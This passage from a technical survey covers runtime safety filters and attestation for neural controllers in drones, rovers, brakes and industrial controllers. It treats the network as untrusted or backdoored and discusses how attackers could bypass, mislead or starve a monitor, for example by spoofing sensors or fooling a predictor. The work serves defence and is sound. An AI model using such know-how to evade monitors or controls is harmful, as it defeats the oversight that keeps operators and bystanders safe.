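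The same amendment moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets out which of the Act's requirements the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Those requirements do not include Article 43 of the Act, which contains the rule on changes determined in advance. Manufacturers may not need that rule, because the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. For aircraft, the amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

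The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

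Such a plan could work with stateful proofs in, for example, an insulin pump that adjusts its controller to each patient. The plan would fix the training code, the permitted range of the weights and the test that new weights must pass. The pump could then prove that it had followed all three, and the manufacturer would not need to see the patient's data.

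## Can a small fixed program be attested in place of the network?

When an operator attests a network, someone has to approve new weights after every round of training, and approved weights can still produce a dangerous command. The main alternative is to leave the network untrusted and have the device attest a safety filter, a short program that training never changes. The filter sits between the network and the motors and stops commands that would break a stated limit.

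Engineers then no longer have to prove that the network's command f(x) is acceptable for every input x in X, the set of inputs the drone will meet. With a filter s, they must show instead that

s(x, u) is acceptable for every x in X and every command u

The network no longer appears in the condition. Its weights can change, or contain a backdoor, without affecting the guarantee.

### The Simplex architecture

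Engineers usually build such a filter on the Simplex architecture, which they first used to test new controllers on dangerous machines. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. A second copy of the network would fail on the same inputs, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends a backup that works differently.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, balanced a pendulum on a motorised arm with a network of 769 trained numbers. They first estimated the states from which the backup controller can restore balance, and described them with the formula

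xᵀPx < 1

The monitor computes xᵀPx every 2 ms, where x holds two angles and two speeds, and P is a fixed table of 16 numbers. If the value reaches 1, the backup takes over, and the network regains control only when the value falls below 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards a fall and the backup recovered it.

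One bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. A rigorous monitor would therefore test the predicted next state instead of the current one. Nesti and colleagues left out this test to save time and because the problem never occurred in their experiments.

### An altitude limit in numbers

Cao and colleagues limited height to 2.5 m and speed along each axis to 5 m/s in their quadrotor task. Checking these limits separately is not enough, because an aircraft climbing at 4 m/s at a height of 2.4 m is within both limits but cannot stop in the remaining 10 cm.

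The filter has to compare the remaining height with the stopping distance. Suppose the backup controller cuts the thrust to about half the aircraft's weight. This slows the climb by a = 5 m/s² and leaves the rotors fast enough to keep the aircraft level. Allow τ = 0.05 s for the sensors and motors to respond and for the wait until the next check. In the worst case, the network commands full thrust during all of that time and accelerates the aircraft upwards by A = 10 m/s². If the aircraft is climbing at speed v, it will rise by at most

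d = vτ + ½Aτ² + (v + Aτ)² / 2a

The first two terms give the rise during the delay, and the last gives the braking distance. The filter passes on the network's command if the current height plus d is at most 2.5 m. Otherwise the backup takes over.

| Climbing speed | Room needed to stop | Greatest height at which the network keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.04 m | 2.46 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.29 m | 2.21 m |
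| 2 m/s | 0.74 m | 1.76 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.39 m | 1.11 m |
| 4 m/s | 2.24 m | 0.26 m |

Without the delay, stopping from 2 m/s would take 0.40 m, so the 0.05 s delay nearly doubles the stopping distance. Since τ includes the wait until the next check, an aircraft that passes one check still has room to stop if it fails the next. It therefore never rises above 2.5 m, whatever the network commands, as long as the numbers in the formula are right.

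### What the evidence has to cover

The filter protects the aircraft only if an attacker can't change it, mislead it or bypass it.

| Part | What an attacker could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| Code of the filter and the backup controller | Make the filter pass every command |
| Parameters: the height limit, a, A and τ | Raise the limit from 2.5 m to 250 m |
| Sensor path: the drivers and the code that computes height and speed | Report a height of 1 m at 10 m |
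| Control of the motor outputs | Send commands to the motors directly |
| Processor time | Keep the filter from running |

On a chip with TrustZone-M, the first four parts can go into the Secure World, and the network can stay in the Non-Secure World with no access to the motor outputs. The device's PSA token then covers the filter's firmware, though parameters stored as separate settings need their own measurement. SA4P's peripheral guard controls access to the same outputs but does not examine individual commands.

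A program this small can also provide stronger evidence with little overhead. The altitude filter has one branch, so a control-flow log with one bit per branch would grow by 500 bits per second, or about 38 kB over a ten-minute flight. The verifier could use the log to see how often the backup had taken over.

### Systems that protect the check

*Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan and Mohan, 2019) describes Contego-TEE, which is based on Simplex and runs its checks in TrustZone's Secure World. A modified operating system sends every actuator command there before it reaches the hardware. The checker tests whether the program may use that actuator, whether the program has sent too many commands in the current period, and whether the command fits the sensor readings. It can drop a bad command or replace it with a safe one. Replacement suits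 machines such as drones, which may crash if they receive no new commands.

The test machine was a small line-following rover controlled by a Raspberry Pi 3. When malicious code sent a command to switch off one of the motors, the checker substituted the right command and the rover kept moving. When the code sent a burst of requests to speed up, the checker ignored the extra ones. The checks added 34 to 43 ms in the worst case. Hasan and Mohan consider this delay acceptable for control loops of 15 Hz or slower, but the quadrotor would miss about 20 control steps in that time.

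Contego-TEE's rules are also hard to transfer to a neural network. The researchers wrote them by reading the rover's control program: turn one way if the line sensor reads below −2,500, turn the other way if it reads above 2,500, and otherwise go straight. These rules predict the correct command, so they largely repeat the controller. Nobody can condense a network's weights into three such rules, so a filter for a network has to judge a command's effect instead of predicting the command.

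A check can be much faster on a microcontroller. Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025), in *CyFence*, protected a car's anti-lock brakes, which control how much the wheels skid. In normal operation, the skid approaches its target along a predictable curve, so the check computes

bounds(t) = target ± e^(−ωξt)

where ω and ξ describe how quickly the brakes respond and how strongly they damp oscillations. If the skid leaves these bounds, a second controller takes over. The whole check took 502 µs on a Cortex-M33, or 27 µs with a table of precomputed values. That is 25% or 1.4% of the quadrotor's 2 ms step.

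They simulated a car braking from 35 to 5 m/s while an attacker changed the target from its normal value of 0.12.

| Attacker's target | Time to detection | Extra distance without CyFence | Extra distance with CyFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 0.76 m | 0.69 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 8.99 m | 1.32 m |
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 27.81 m | 0.99 m |

CyFence detected the most violent attack soonest, so the intermediate attack did the most damage. CyFence's bounds assume a linear controller that settles on a fixed target. A neural policy doesn't come with a settling curve like that, so the quadrotor needs physical limits, such as the one on altitude.

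The check also has to run on time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demo*, simulated a drone whose compromised operating system halved the processor's speed. The control software no longer had enough processor time, and the drone drifted more than 3 m off course, far enough to hit factory machinery.

RT-TEE (Wang and colleagues, 2022) prevented this by refusing the request to slow the processor. It guarantees processor time to trusted code. It needs hardware that can isolate every device on the chip, a protected timer that takes the processor back from untrusted software, and a clock that software cannot change. A small trusted scheduler divides time between trusted and untrusted software, while the more complicated scheduling of ordinary tasks stays outside the trusted computing base. RT-TEE also limits how long untrusted software can occupy a sensor or motor connection. Its designers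 have built a version for microcontrollers. *FC-TEE*, a related design for low-cost drones, isolates the privileged tasks of the flight software and reports an average additional overhead of 2.7%.

Filters that restrain neural controllers have mostly run on larger computers. Nesti and colleagues used a neural network to drive a rover down a corridor, running the network and a monitor in separate virtual machines on one board. The monitor lowered the speed limit as obstacles came closer, then stopped the rover. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command followed within 100 ms.

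The vehicle in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) runs its network on an external computer and the 100 Hz loop that drives its motors on a microcontroller. If a similar drone ran the filter on its microcontroller, it would need to attest only that chip.

The micro policies that Cao and colleagues timed leave enough processor time for a check as fast as CyFence's. But none of these systems combines a neural flight controller, a protected filter on the same microcontroller, and remote attestation of that filter.

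### When a limit is wrong or not enough

A stopping distance is only as accurate as the physical model used to calculate it. Suppose the filter also enforces a minimum height. At full thrust, which is 1.75 times its weight, a descending Crazyflie decelerates at about 7.4 m/s² and stops from 3 m/s in 0.61 m. If a load adds 15% to the weight, stopping takes 0.88 m, and a filter still using 0.61 m would start braking 27 cm too low.

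Engineers can plan for the heaviest load and the weakest battery, and a few physical quantities are much easier to check than 1,604 weights. Engineers can also leave a margin. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a real quadrotor flew along a cluttered hallway with a filter that adjusted unsafe commands. Modelling errors sometimes pushed the filter's internal safety margin slightly below zero, but the aircraft never broke its obstacle limits.

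Margins also help against sensor noise. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) reports that standard filters using raw sensor readings kept a simulated machine safe in only 64% of runs, but in all runs with an extra buffer distance. Smoothing the readings first made the results worse because it removed the filters' control over the machine.

A buffer does not protect against a spoofed altitude sensor, and Longari and colleagues assume that readings from external sensors are genuine. A better defence is to give the filter its own sensor. The rover's monitor used only a laser scanner that the virtual machine running the network could not control.

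Wide margins can, however, make a filter intervene unnecessarily. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) examines a filter added to a network that keeps small drones apart. The filter looked only one step ahead, using distance and closing speed. It overrode the network in harmless encounters and disrupted manoeuvres that would have resolved the conflict. Replacing the network's observations with worst-case estimates, without altering its commands, avoided these problems. But the aircraft's safety then depends on how the network responds, and the filter was supposed to remove that dependence.

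The rover had a similar weakness. Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at its sides small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a 2 m wide corridor. They considered this safe partly because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. A simulated attack doubled the network's commands. The rover weaved but reached the end without a collision because the speed limits took effect. A stricter design would have set the side zones for the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s and accepted more stops.

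A drone can do harm without breaking any limit on height, speed or distance, for example by filming through a bedroom window or delivering a parcel to the wrong house. Engineers can prevent some of these harms with further limits, such as a ban on flying over certain gardens, but the operator has to prevent the rest by other means, such as approving each mission. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes monitors that also check a symbolic description of the surroundings. Such a monitor could apply richer rules, but if a learned model produces the description, that model has to be trusted too.

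A malicious network could also end every flight early by triggering the backup, though it could not take the quadrotor above 2.5 m.

### Comparing behaviour with a prediction

Programmable logic controllers, the computers that run much industrial machinery, often have neither the hardware for attestation nor software the owner can change. Behaviour-based checks monitor such a controller from outside.

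*PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) encodes a measurement of the controller's memory in the order of a robot arm's operations. The small changes in order do not affect the arm's work, but they leave a distinctive pattern in the sensor readings, which a remote verifier uses to check the measurement. The system detected the tested attacks with 97% accuracy. A quadrotor in flight has much less freedom to reorder its actions.

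In *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions*, Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2021) translated the programs of six controllers in a water-treatment testbed into Python, ran them on random inputs, and trained a neural network to predict each controller's commands. A separate device can read the real controller's inputs and raise an alarm if the controller's commands differ from the prediction.

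With 90,000 training examples per controller, the networks predicted at least 99.3% of commands correctly. In four hours of data from the real plant, five of the six had false-alarm rates of 0.4% or less, but the sixth was wrong 24% of the time because it misjudged one common combination of inputs. After Chen and colleagues added that case to the training data, its false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, apparently on the same plant data. At 500 predictions per second, even that rate would mean a false alarm every 20 s.

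The predictors detected all 120 random changes made to the control programs, each tested on 1,000 inputs for which it altered a command. A change that takes effect only after a rare trigger would stay hidden until then, and random changes may be easier to detect than deliberate ones.

An attacker who knows the predictor could also alter the sensor readings to mislead it. The table shows how often this succeeded.

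| Largest change to a reading | Any wrong prediction | The wrong prediction that hides a given command |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4% | 0.18% |
| 5% | 53.5% | 1.43% |
| 10% | 61.0% | 1.59% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding an altered command in this way is impractical. However, these are shares of randomly sampled situations, and an attacker who can wait for a suitable one has better odds. An attacker could also cause false alarms (middle column) until the staff stopped responding to them.

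A quadrotor's policy is so small that a second chip could run an exact copy instead of an approximate predictor. If both chips used the same inputs and arithmetic, any difference between their outputs would reveal tampering. But the copy would also repeat every mistake of the approved network, so the comparison would not detect those mistakes.

### Certifying a tested property

Property attestation provides evidence of something about a model beyond its hash, such as its accuracy on a named test set or the data used to train it. Protected hardware runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model and the data. Laminator (2024) does this in Intel SGX. PAL*M (2026) extends it to large language models, using Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia graphics processors with similar protection.

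In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence describes the protected environment only at the start. An attacker who exploits a bug in a machine-learning library could later swap the weights or send a customer's request to a cheaper model. Their system, EVOLVE, brings proof of execution from microcontrollers to servers. A modified compiler routes the program's computed function calls, and its memory writes other than those to local variables, through a small monitor. The monitor keeps an EXEC flag like APEX's, and EVOLVE's evidence covers the input, the output and this flag. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks.

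Microcontrollers lack the hardware these systems use and have too little memory for large test sets and machine-learning libraries. TrustZone-M can isolate code, but the secure memory on VECODI's board was too small even for its test network.

A protected server could run the test instead of the drone, by flying the policy in simulation. If the policy completes 459 simulated flights without a failure, this establishes with 99% confidence that it fails at most 1% of such flights, because a worse policy would pass all 459 with a probability below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%. The server would sign the result with the hash of the finished firmware, and the drone would attest that hash. The operator would no longer have to trust the supplier's account of the test, but the simulator could still be wrong. The policies that crashed in the experiments of Cao and colleagues had passed a test of this kind.

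### Hardware that demands a proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated specification. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a short program can check one. They argue that this protection would hold even against a far more intelligent adversary, since no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. Because proofs about large networks are difficult, they suggest using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that can be verified.

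A drone could require such a proof before each update, much as CASU requires an authentication code. For a small network, the proof could be a list of input ranges, like the three that covered every tilt in the earlier verification example. Computing bounds for each range would take the chip roughly as long as two inferences. For the largest policy timed by Cao and colleagues, a million ranges would take about nine minutes, which is acceptable once per update. But each range needs an upper and a lower limit for each of twelve inputs, so the list would be 96 MB and the chip would have to receive it in pieces. The proof would also cover only single commands, not the whole flight.

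Critics doubt that such proofs can establish enough about the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that proofs apply to models, and that nobody can model people and their surroundings completely or measure their state precisely enough to prove an absence of harm. Dickson thought a guarantee about a physical machine would need continuing inspection of the machine as well as a proof. The attacks on VRASED, which had machine-checked proofs, support part of this criticism. A voltage fault could also make the chip skip the proof check.

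Defenders can reply that a proof can be useful without covering every harm. A proof that the altitude filter never passes a command when the current height plus d exceeds 2.5 m covers only numbers inside the chip. Whether the aircraft then stays below 2.5 m depends on its actual deceleration and the altimeter's accuracy, which engineers have to measure.
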